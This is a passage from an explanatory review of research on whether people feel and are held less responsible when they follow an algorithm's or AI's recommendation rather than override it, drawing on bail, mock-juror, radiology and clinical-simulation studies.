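Albright interprets the recommendation as reducing judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can attribute the decision to the legislature. In New York, judges reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a defendant released on low bail went on to kill, a prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't match the defendant's risk assessment. The abstract on Albright's page at the Minneapolis Fed makes only the weaker claim that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions".

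The caution is sensible because the study separates the effect of information about the defendant from a recommendation's other effects, but it doesn't separate excuse from justification. Judges had previously released only 32% of defendants without money bail, but about 90% qualified for the new recommendation, so the legislature was clearly asking for more leniency. A judge could have considered that request a good reason to comply, even if the judge learned nothing about the defendant and wasn't looking for someone to blame.

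The study doesn't rule out the omission explanation either. Not requiring money is arguably the more passive choice, and under the new law judges had to give a reason if they required money against the recommendation. Every recommendation also favored the same option, so the study can't separate the burden of deviating from a reclassification of following as an omission.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. The advice was presumably no more reliable before elections than at other times, so a plausible explanation is that judges followed it to protect themselves from blame. But a judge who fears the voters has a reason to detain defendants who seem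 dangerous whether or not an algorithm recommends it.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, likewise describes judges as using risk scores to manage their own legitimacy.

### Clinicians who would rather not disagree

Clinicians may seek the same protection. Albright mentions medical professionals who hesitate to depart from an algorithm for fear of liability, and quotes a school therapist who asks, about someone a program rates as high risk, "you're just going to let them go?" The therapist sees letting the person go as the choice that needs defending, even though it involves doing nothing.

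Patients may add to this pressure. A British project asked a panel of patients to review six scenarios in which a clinician used an AI system. When the clinician and the AI disagreed, the patients were confused and less confident in the clinician. If a patient came to harm where national guidance was unclear, the panel expected the clinician to take the blame, particularly if the clinician had rejected the AI's suggestion, but also if the clinician had accepted it.

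The project's researchers worry that clinicians will knowingly choose a treatment they consider worse. Suppose a doctor thinks treatment A has an 80% chance of being right and B only 20%, but the AI recommends B. The doctor might choose B because that choice is easier to defend.

Whether this is purely defensive depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, whichever treatment is correct, and its mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's. The odds in favor of B after the advice are

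(0.2 / 0.8) × a / (1 − a),

which exceed 1 only if a is greater than 0.8. A doctor who follows an AI that is right 90% of the time is therefore making the better choice, and has a justification. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, A remains the better choice, and a doctor who still picks B for protection has at most an excuse.

Neither doctor fits the omission explanation. A doctor who weighs up which choice would be easier to defend is well aware of choosing.

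There is little direct testimony from clinicians, though. The therapist's remark is an anecdote, and the panel consisted of patients. The doctors in the Nashville trial declined most of the advice to treat that they received, so the reluctance to disagree is far from universal. (They heard that advice from a human specialist, who may have been easier to argue with than a recorded score.)

### Measuring felt responsibility

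Psychologists distinguish a *judgment* of agency, which people report when asked whether they caused an outcome, from a *feeling* of agency, which accompanies an action without reflection. They often measure the feeling by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter than it was when they acted voluntarily, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger feeling of agency.

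People can judge that they caused an outcome without feeling agency over it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had participants press a key to instruct a computer, which then acted and produced an outcome. Interval estimates suggested that participants felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. When asked, though, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. A doctor could likewise feel little agency when clicking "accept" and still conclude on reflection that they caused the bleed. However, the study's participants were instructing a computer, whereas a doctor who follows an algorithm is receiving the instruction.

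*Only giving orders?* studied people who received instructions from another person rather than an algorithm. Participants pressed keys, which sometimes delivered an electric shock. They rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they received orders. They also estimated a longer interval between the keypress and its effect when they were coerced. People can therefore feel less like the author of an outcome even when they physically cause it. But an order leaves much less choice than advice, and these participants still accepted a good deal of responsibility.

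*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. They made these decisions without AI support, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative one. The AI influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. Agency, measured implicitly, increased in the morally difficult situations.

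The cadets' lower ratings are good evidence that AI support can reduce felt responsibility, but they do little to show why, because all three explanations predict a fall. The study also compared working with an AI to working without one, so it doesn't show whether cadets felt less responsible when they followed the AI than when they overrode it.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to asking people whether they had acted. In it, 274 participants oversaw a delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, the screen listed six possible actions. One group could select any of the six, while for the other groups an AI had grayed out two, four or five of them as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. The AI always left the correct action available until the last emergency, in which every action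 led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" and "I caused the drone to crash".

Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than the others and rated their causal role lower. They had clicked on an action like everyone else, so the lack of movement in a typical omission can't explain the difference. At first sight, this finding supports the omission explanation, because these participants did what the machine proposed and felt that they had not quite caused the result.

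But these participants also had only one action available. The causality score combined "I caused the drone to crash" with two statements about whether the participant could have avoided or prevented the crash, and someone with one option has good reason to disagree with those two. Participants who could choose between two actions felt about as responsible as those who could choose among six, even though the AI had ruled out most of the alternatives. Felt responsibility depended on whether any real choice remained, and a doctor who can decline a recommendation still has one. The companion paper *Give Me a Choice* (2024) reports that having a choice also made participants feel more autonomous and find the task more meaningful, and that these effects grew over time.

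Participants' ratings of the AI and its developer give little support to the excuse explanation. If participants with one option had shifted the fault elsewhere, they should have rated the AI or its developer as more responsible. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups. Faas and colleagues report in their results that ratings of the AI differed between the groups with one and six options, but they write in their abstract that these ratings did not change.

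Other evidence is less direct. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high involvement by an AI. As the AI's involvement increased, ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a 7-point scale, and ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Ratings of control and of psychological ownership of the decision also fell. But the scenarios told readers how much authority the human had, so readers were partly repeating what they had been told.

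MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* says there is growing evidence that AI makes users feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions. Its first example is a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the car more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. But the respondents generally said they accepted responsibility, so the study is stronger evidence of inattention than of feeling less responsible.

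### The question that studies have not asked

No study covered here asked people who followed an algorithm's recommendation whether they had acted or merely let something happen, so the evidence for the omission explanation is indirect. Lower ratings of responsibility or causation are compatible with it, but people would also give lower ratings if they thought an adviser shared the responsibility or if they had no real choice.

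These experiments also don't test whether having to click to follow advice changes how responsible people feel. Leib and colleagues' decision-makers, like those in the experiments with random advice, selected an option whether or not they followed the advice. An experiment would have to let some participants follow by clicking and others by waiting, and then ask how responsible they felt. If the click made no difference, the omission explanation would need another account of why following feels passive.

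*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, a theoretical paper, distinguishes agency over a decision from agency over the action and its outcome, and predicts that AI suggestions will reduce only people's sense of having made the decision. If so, a doctor could say, "I gave the drug and it caused the bleed, but I didn't really decide to give it." This doctor would feel less responsible but would still describe giving the drug as an action. Researchers who asked only "How responsible do you feel?" could not distinguish this doctor from one who felt they had done nothing.

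## How jurors and doctors judge following and overriding

Jurors must decide whether a doctor was at fault without being able to know how the decision felt to the doctor. They learn only what the algorithm recommended, what the doctor did and what happened to the patient. Researchers have given mock jurors many such cases. The most useful ones for this question are those in which the doctor must act either way, because a preference for inaction can't then explain the verdicts.

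### Two doses of a cancer drug

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, wrote four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in all four versions.

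The researchers ran the experiment in March 2020 with American adults, each of whom read one version of the story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a high rating means a low risk of liability. The researchers excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished, mostly for failing questions about the story. Of the 1,356 who remained, 761 had read about a doctor who followed the advice and 595 about one who overrode it, which suggests that the override versions were harder to understand. Tobia and colleagues report that including everyone did not change the results.

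Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors from four German university hospitals (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts have no malpractice juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The laypeople imagined being jurors, and the doctors imagined being these experts. All read that the treatment had caused the patient's decline, then rated whether "other reasonably careful medical practitioners" could have made the decision.

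The table gives the average ratings, arranged by what the doctor did.

| Participants | Followed, standard dose | Followed, nonstandard dose | Overrode, standard dose | Overrode, nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 5.09 | 4.55 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.16 | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 6.07 | 5.79 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.80 | 4.94 | 4.73 |

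(The article prints the German doctors' second rating as 60.07, which is impossible on a 7-point scale. Its confidence intervals put the figure about 0.03 above 6.03 and 0.28 above 5.79, so it must be 6.07.)

### Two effects that add up or cancel out

Both papers group these ratings by what the AI recommended and whether the doctor accepted it. Jurors rate accepting standard advice much more favorably than rejecting it, but rate accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice similarly. A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice also gives the standard dose, which jurors favor, so the similar ratings don't show that jurors are indifferent to overriding such advice. To separate the effect of the dose from the effect of following the advice, we have to compare doctors who gave the same dose.

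In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose received a rating of 5.77 if they had followed the AI and 4.55 if they had overridden it, a gap of 1.22. The gap was the same for doctors who gave the nonstandard dose, who received 5.09 and 3.87. Doctors who gave the standard dose received ratings 0.68 higher than those who gave the nonstandard dose, whether they followed the AI or overrode it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, both effects favored following it, so following was rated 1.90 higher than overriding. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the effects conflicted, and following was rated only 0.54 higher.

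The next table repeats this calculation for each group. Where the gap differed between the two doses, it gives the average.

| Participants | Advantage of following over overriding | Advantage of the standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| American adults, 2023 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| German doctors | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| German adults | 0.19 | 0.33 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the German doctors' preference for the standard dose. The papers report the test of that preference as an interaction between the recommendation and the doctor's decision. The German adults' preference for following was barely significant (p = 0.04).

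Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication showing that the pattern is stable over time. The direction held, but the advantage of following fell by about two thirds, from roughly 0.7 standard deviations to 0.25. The new question was worded differently and explicitly mentioned the acceptance or rejection, so the drop doesn't prove that Americans have become more tolerant of doctors who override AI, but it does make the figure of 1.22 unreliable.

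The paper also says that AI advice influenced German doctors comparatively strongly. But their advantage of 0.50 is barely larger than the later American one, and with so few doctors the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The doctors were clearly more lenient overall than the American adults, by about 0.7 points. They were judging a fictional colleague, so their ratings are weak evidence of how responsible they would feel themselves.

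### What the chemotherapy case can and can't settle

The doctor in this story gives a powerful drug whether following or overriding the recommendation. Participants nevertheless rated overriding as less reasonable, even when comparing doctors who had given the same dose. Omission bias in the physical sense can't explain this, because every doctor gave the drug. A preference for the conventional treatment can't explain it either, because the difference remained when the dose was the same. Jurors therefore seem to penalize doctors for departing from the recommendation itself.

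This fits the reclassification hypothesis, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether a doctor who followed the advice had acted or had let something happen. Participants may have seen following the advice as an ordinary action with a good reason. They may also have seen it as the normal thing to do. When Tobia and colleagues asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision, the ratings showed the same pattern, so the recommendation may have produced a normality bias.

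Another problem is that the patient always comes to harm, which gives participants a hint about who was right. The AI's advice appears to have failed if the doctor followed it and to have been correct if the doctor overrode it. Tobia and colleagues themselves describe the doctors who overrode it as having rejected correct advice. Harm from one dose doesn't prove that the other would have worked, but many participants probably assumed that it would have. They would then have been comparing a doctor misled by a good system with a doctor who ignored the right answer, so it isn't surprising that they preferred the first, even if they didn't think of following as inaction.

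Hindsight doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023) asked 730 British adults to imagine seeing a family doctor about stomach pain and constipation. The doctor consults a computer program, which lists several harmless explanations and one serious disease, and recommends a test to rule the disease out. The doctor either follows the advice or doesn't. Participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 before they learned their diagnosis. If the test was noninvasive, they were about 20 points more satisfied with a doctor who followed the advice.

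Participants then learned the diagnosis. For the noninvasive test, the advantage of following was about 17 points if the disease turned out to be minor and 31 if it was serious. Knowing the outcome made people harsher toward doctors who overrode good advice, but they already disliked overriding before they learned the diagnosis.

Even when the doctor missed a serious disease, it was soon found another way and did the patient no material harm, so participants weren't reacting to an injury either. Unlike in the chemotherapy story, overriding here meant doing nothing, and people still liked it less. But being less satisfied with a doctor isn't the same as blaming them. Skipping a test for a serious disease can also look careless with or without a computer, and Nurek and Kostopoulou suspect that this bothered their participants. They had no version in which the program advised *against* a test,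 so they couldn't check whether people would also dislike a doctor who ordered one anyway.

### Whether following helps or overriding hurts

People may blame a doctor more for overriding an AI than for following it because they are more lenient when the doctor follows it, because they add blame when the doctor overrides it, or both. The chemotherapy experiments can't separate these possibilities, since every version included an AI. Researchers need a comparison with a doctor who made the same mistake without AI advice.

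Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, compared judgments of following and overriding among 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates. In their second experiment, a doctor made an error after agreeing with a computerized aid, following it against his own opinion, defying it, or using no aid. Compared with the doctor who used no aid, participants found less fault with the one who had agreed with the aid or followed it, and about as much with the one who had defied it.

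A larger experiment about radiologists suggests the opposite. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published it in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the main results. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some read that the radiologist had no AI, while others read that an AI had examined the same images and had either missed the problem too or found it.

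| Brain bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Agreeing with the AI helped the radiologist by about six percentage points, and disagreeing with it hurt by almost twenty. Leib and colleagues also found both effects when people punished selfish choices, but there, following a recommendation reduced punishment somewhat more than overriding one increased it. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the case.

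In every version, the radiologist looks at a scan and reports no bleeding, and only the AI's finding changes. But jurors can also infer from that finding how hard the bleed was to see. If the AI spotted it, a careful radiologist probably should have as well, and if the AI missed it, the radiologist's mistake is easier to forgive. The doctor in the chemotherapy story knowingly chooses one of two treatments, whereas the radiologist's fault is a failure to find something. A correct flag from the AI is therefore evidence of poor work as well as a recommendation that the radiologist rejected.

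It is also unclear whether the radiologist's mistake counts as an omission. Missing a bleed suggests an omission, but in the stroke case the radiologist also reported a clear scan, which allowed doctors to give the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding much worse. No radiologist in the experiment followed a false alarm and reported a bleed that wasn't there, so the results can't show whether jurors would forgive a harmful intervention that an AI had recommended.

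Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, presents findings of this kind as a warning to doctors. The headline covers disagreement in general, but the radiology experiment only tested disagreements in which the AI was right. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to be sued for it.

### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up by the same research group, which suggests that jurors don't penalize every departure from a recommendation equally and that how the doctor arrived at it matters a great deal. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed the brain bleed although the AI had flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and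 after seeing the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion each time.

Of the participants who read about a single reading, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) of those who read about a double reading. The second figure is close to the one for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, although the two experiments had different participants.

The obvious explanation is that a second look seems more careful. Jurors may excuse an override if they can see that the doctor thought about it, in which case much of the "penalty for overriding" is a penalty for apparent carelessness. But the order of events could also have changed what jurors treat as the default. If a radiologist has already called the scan clear, overriding the AI's flag would mean sticking with an earlier decision, and following it would mean changing that decision. The experiment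 can't separate these explanations, because the second version changed both the number of readings and their order. A version with two readings after the AI's result would help.

The researchers worry about how radiologists will respond to this legal risk. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, thinks the consequences of disagreeing with the AI are already serious enough to discourage radiologists from doing so. Patients then face anxiety and additional scans.

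### To operate or not to operate

An older experiment comes closest to the four cases of the doctor with the blood thinner, because its computerized scoring system could recommend either acting or holding back. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow filmed a realistic malpractice trial about a patient with possible appendicitis and sent it on DVD to 1,000 American adults, of whom 655 returned usable answers. The trial had eight versions, which varied whether the patient had many or few symptoms of appendicitis, whether the doctor operated, and whether the doctor used the scoring system, which would recommend surgery only for the patient with many symptoms. The patient suffered the same bad outcome in every version.

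In *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2006), the 249 jurors who found that the doctor had not met the standard of care then rated how much punishment he deserved. They were harsher toward a doctor who had used the decision aid and defied it, whether it had recommended surgery or advised against it. They judged a doctor who defied advice to operate more harshly even though he had physically done nothing.

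Unlike the chemotherapy study, the experiment also included, as a control, doctors who made the same decision about a patient with the same symptoms but didn't have the aid. The extra punishment was therefore for consulting the aid and then going against it, not simply for making a decision that the symptoms contradicted.

That is what one would expect if jurors took the recommendation as their baseline, but also if they thought the doctor had ignored a second, independent warning. The punishment ratings come only from jurors who had already found the doctor liable, so the groups are not fully comparable if the versions persuaded different kinds of jurors to do so.

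The findings on verdicts are less clear. In the 2006 conference report, jurors were more likely to find against a doctor who defied advice to operate. But the published article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), reports that using an aid did not influence the verdict, which depended on whether the doctor's decision suited the symptoms. The finding about punishment appears in both versions, so it is safer to rely on.

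### Earlier studies in which computers made doctors look worse

These results may seem surprising next to the older experiments in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007). Students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or a possible blood clot in a deep vein, and they rated doctors who used a computer aid as less capable than doctors who did not.

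The two findings concern different judgments. The students compared a doctor who used an aid with one who managed without it. As Nurek and Kostopoulou point out, both doctors reached the same diagnosis, so the one who needed no help looked like the better diagnostician. The jurors in the later studies mostly judged how a doctor responded to advice already given. Someone can think a doctor less skilled for consulting a computer and still blame the doctor less for following its advice.

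Pezzo and Pezzo's first experiment, with 59 undergraduates, found a similar pattern within a single story. Participants judged a doctor who had used an aid less negatively than one who hadn't when the diagnosis was wrong, and less positively when it was right. They apparently gave the computer part of both the blame and the credit. If the aid only justified the doctor's decision, it wouldn't reduce the credit for a good one, so sound advice can't be the only reason that followers receive less blame.

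The advice also counts against doctors only if they have seen it. In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2022) described a doctor who misdiagnosed a patient without consulting an available aid. Participants rated this doctor no lower than one in a story that mentioned no aid, even when they read that the aid was more accurate than the doctor. They gave low ratings to a doctor who consulted the aid and ignored its advice.

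Participants were lenient toward a doctor who didn't check a superior tool, which suggests that they weren't mainly punishing carelessness, but blamed doctors for overriding a known recommendation in itself. However, participants knew that following the ignored advice would have prevented the mistake. They couldn't tell whether the unconsulted aid would have done so, because they never learned what it would have recommended.

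## Cases in which following feels like acting again

Even if following advice can come to feel like doing nothing, it should still feel like acting in some situations. A doctor who has decided against a blood thinner, and then gives it because an algorithm recommends it, has changed their decision and may well feel that they acted. The same could happen when the advice looks dangerous, when the system gives no clear advice, or when the recommended act is fatal. Researchers have studied most of these situations, but again without asking whether following felt like an action.

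### When the doctor has already decided

If a doctor decides before seeing the advice, that first decision may serve as the baseline, and following different advice would mean departing from it. The radiologist who read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result was in this position.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, and an AI flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven saw the flags together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the flags and could revise their answers.

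Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Where they had disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5% of the time. They reported 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% for the radiologists who saw the flags from the start. With so few participants this gap could be chance, but a second comparison found a similar pattern. A flag appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%, so the researchers could compare findings just above and just below that level. The flag itself raised the chance that a radiologist reported a finding by about 24 percentage points when it was visible from the start, and by about 11 when it came afterwards.

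The effort of clicking doesn't explain the difference. The software set every answer to "no" by default, so accepting a flag took the same click in both groups for a radiologist who had not yet reported a finding. Distrust of a poor system isn't a good explanation either, since the AI was right more often (94%) than the radiologists who decided first (90%).

The eight radiologists were also more likely to change their reports to match the AI when that meant adding a finding than when it meant withdrawing one. They added 47 findings that the AI had flagged and withdrew 18 that it had not. The published percentages imply that they made the change in roughly one in ten disagreements of the first kind and about one in forty of the second.

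Regret is one possible reason for such stubbornness. *Revisions and Regret* (Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen, 2013) suggests that changing a decision has a drawback of its own, perhaps because people regret changed decisions more. In the University of Oslo's *The cost of changing your mind*, Kirkebøen explains that a wrong answer feels worse if you gave up the right one for it than if you chose it first. By this reasoning, a doctor who abandons a correct judgment to follow bad advice would feel *more* responsible than one who never formed a judgment. But the radiologists' earlier conclusions may also have shaped how they read the X-rays, which would keep them from changing their answers even if they never thought about regret.

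People who decide before seeing a recommendation don't always resist it. In a simulated intensive care unit, 38 doctors prescribed doses for patients, saw an AI's recommendation, and then prescribed again. They changed at least one dose in 46% of cases. The radiologists had to say yes or no, but these doctors could move a dose part of the way toward the AI's figure, and a small adjustment may not feel like a reversal.

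Drug alerts create the same sequence, because prescribing software usually warns doctors after they have begun an order. To follow the alert, the doctor has to change or abandon that order. Doctors often override these alerts, but many are irrelevant to the patient, so the overrides don't prove that following an alert feels like acting.

Some interruptions do work. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a systematic review, describes an American system that prompted doctors whenever they ordered certain intravenous drugs that also came in oral form. Average intravenous doses fell by 11.1% and oral doses rose by 3.7%. Most intravenous prescribing continued, although some patients can't take oral medicine. The prompt also offered a replacement, so a doctor could follow it and still finish prescribing. A stop alert with no alternative might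 meet more resistance, but the review's figures don't allow that comparison.

### When the advice looks dangerous

An algorithm recommends a full dose of blood thinner for a patient the doctor can see is already bleeding. Giving this drug requires a reason, so the recommendation can hardly serve as the baseline. If the doctor lets the order through and the patient dies, "I only followed the recommendation" sounds more like an admission of fault than a defense.

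In the intensive care simulation, doctors examined mannequins that stood in for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations and made the doses dangerously high or low in two of each doctor's six cases. They then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if the system were about to carry it out automatically.

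The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when it includes cases in which a doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, an experimenter playing a nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the dose go ahead.

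The question put the doctors in an objection system, where they could have followed the unsafe advice by staying silent, but they mostly chose to act. Letting a recommendation pass may be easier than objecting, but that did not outweigh a danger the doctors could see.

This is good evidence about what doctors do, at least in a simulation, but not about how they feel. The researchers didn't ask the doctors who let an unsafe dose through how responsible they would be for the result. Some of those doctors may not have considered the dose unsafe. Doctors disagree about the right doses in sepsis, and the doctors in the study would have stopped 29% of the *safe* recommendations, which suggests how much they disagree.

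All of this applies only if the doctor notices the danger. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe. The people who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's test of Claude Code had probably not read it, and people who don't read advice can accept bad advice as easily as good advice.

Unusual advice is also not enough to make following feel like acting. In the 2020 chemotherapy experiment, participants judged following the AI slightly more favorably than rejecting it, even when it recommended the nonstandard dose. But the scenario did not say that the doctor saw any danger in that dose. Adding a sentence in which the doctor notices the danger would show whether this advantage disappears.

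### When the advice is to do nothing

Complete reclassification predicts, rather oddly, that advice to do nothing won't change decisions except through any information it contains, because there is no action for it to turn into an omission. In the earlier threshold example, only advice to treat moved the threshold of a doctor who completely reclassifies.

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), a British study, found nearly the reverse. In the study, 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals read 12 cases of patients receiving antibiotics through a drip and decided whether to switch each patient to oral antibiotics. In some cases they had only the usual information, and in others they also saw recommendations from an AI and from a system based on national guidelines.

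Most decisions were similar with and without this support, and clinicians often ignored advice that was wrong. Where the support made a statistically significant difference, clinicians were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). The change was clearest for a patient whom both systems advised against switching. Most clinicians without support chose to switch that patient, but most with support did not.

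A patient stays on intravenous antibiotics unless someone intervenes. According to *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, 19% of patients in England stay on them despite meeting the criteria for switching, and staff on busy wards can easily miss the review that would prompt the change. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), an account by the research network that ran the study, calls not switching the more cautious option and connects the study's result with a culture of caution that clinicians described in interviews.

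A clinician who is reluctant both to change a treatment and to override advice has two reasons to leave the drip in place when the systems recommend it. If reclassification were complete, reluctance to change the treatment would not be a separate reason, so the study counts somewhat against complete reclassification. But the evidence is thin. The clearest effect came from one case out of 12, and agreement between two systems gives a clinician real information about the patient. When the advice was to switch, many clinicians may have already intended to, so the advice could have changed little. Half of the participants denied that the AI had changed their decisions, so they may not have noticed its influence.

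Following advice to do nothing may feel like an action when everyone expects a rescue, because holding back then needs a defense. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) presents such a case. A runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repairman switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one. The repairman asks an assistant, either a human or a robot, what to do. Participants rated how much blame the assistant deserved for its advice, from 0 to 10.

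| Assistant | Advises switching the train | Advises leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| Robot | 4.16 | 5.26 |

Participants blamed the robot more than the human, and the evidence for this was much stronger when the advice was to leave the train alone. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the kind of advice changed the blame, even for the robot. But participants clearly trusted both kinds of assistant less when the advice was to do nothing (3.92 against 4.66 on a scale from 0 to 7), so they didn't regard that advice as neutral.

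The participants judged the adviser before the repairman decided, so the experiment can't show how they would judge a repairman who followed the advice. They might disapprove of him too, or they might blame him less because they could blame the robot. Starr and colleagues also excluded the 39% of participants in the robot versions who rejected the idea of blaming a robot. People with that view would presumably see little excuse for the repairman.

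### When the system gives no answer

An algorithm may make no recommendation when its prediction for a patient is uncertain, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggested. The doctor then has nothing to follow or override, and giving a blood thinner should feel the same as it did before the hospital bought the software.

This assumes that people treat an algorithm that gives no recommendation as if it were absent. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician diagnosed and chose treatments for nine hospital patients who were short of breath. Any patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, some combination, or none. The clinicians had no AI predictions for the first three patients. For the other six, one group saw an AI's predictions for all three diseases. For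 the other group, the system hid most of the predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

The table covers only the diagnoses on which the AI was nearly always wrong.

| What the clinician saw | Correct diagnoses | Missed when present | Diagnosed when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| The AI's prediction | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| "The model defers to you" | 64% | 46% | 21% |

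When the AI abstained, clinicians regained most of the lost accuracy, but they held back more than they had without AI. Missed treatments rose by 35% and missed diagnoses by 18%, though only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

The clinicians may have taken the AI's abstention as a hint that the disease was absent. They had confirmed beforehand that they understood an abstention was not a prediction either way, but Jabbour and colleagues doubt that this was enough. The AI also kept making predictions about the patient's other possible diseases, which may have drawn attention to those. In either case, an abstention would work like weak advice to withhold treatment, and a doctor who then withheld it would in effect be following the AI. Practice or fatigue could also account for part of the change, because every clinician saw the patients without AI first.

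Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained (1.27 against 1.17 on a four-point scale). A harder decision might feel more like one's own, but the researchers didn't ask about responsibility. They also didn't test cases where two systems give opposite advice. A doctor who follows one system then overrides the other, so there is no single baseline.

### When overriding means more care

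A doctor who overrides an algorithm by ordering an extra scan would probably be judged less harshly than one who overrides it by canceling a scan, because doing more than the software recommends looks thorough. But both doctors depart from the advice, so they should be judged similarly if departing from it is what counts as acting.

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, tested overrides in both directions, which Nurek and Kostopoulou had not done. They asked 1,606 American adults to imagine a lung scan that shows a small nodule. The radiologist recommends either another scan in six months or immediate further imaging. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and said which option they would choose.

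| What the AI recommended | What the radiologist recommended | Agreement with the radiologist | Share choosing the radiologist's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Wait six months | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Wait six months | Wait six months | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Imaging at once | Wait six months | 4.01 | 47.9% |
| Wait six months | Imaging at once | 4.63 | 64.5% |

The first three radiologists give the same advice about the same nodule, so the third's lower rating must come from the AI's contrary recommendation. The fourth also overrides the AI, but to recommend the more active course, and participants agreed with this radiologist as much as with one who used no AI. Participants' ratings of how good each radiologist was followed the same pattern.

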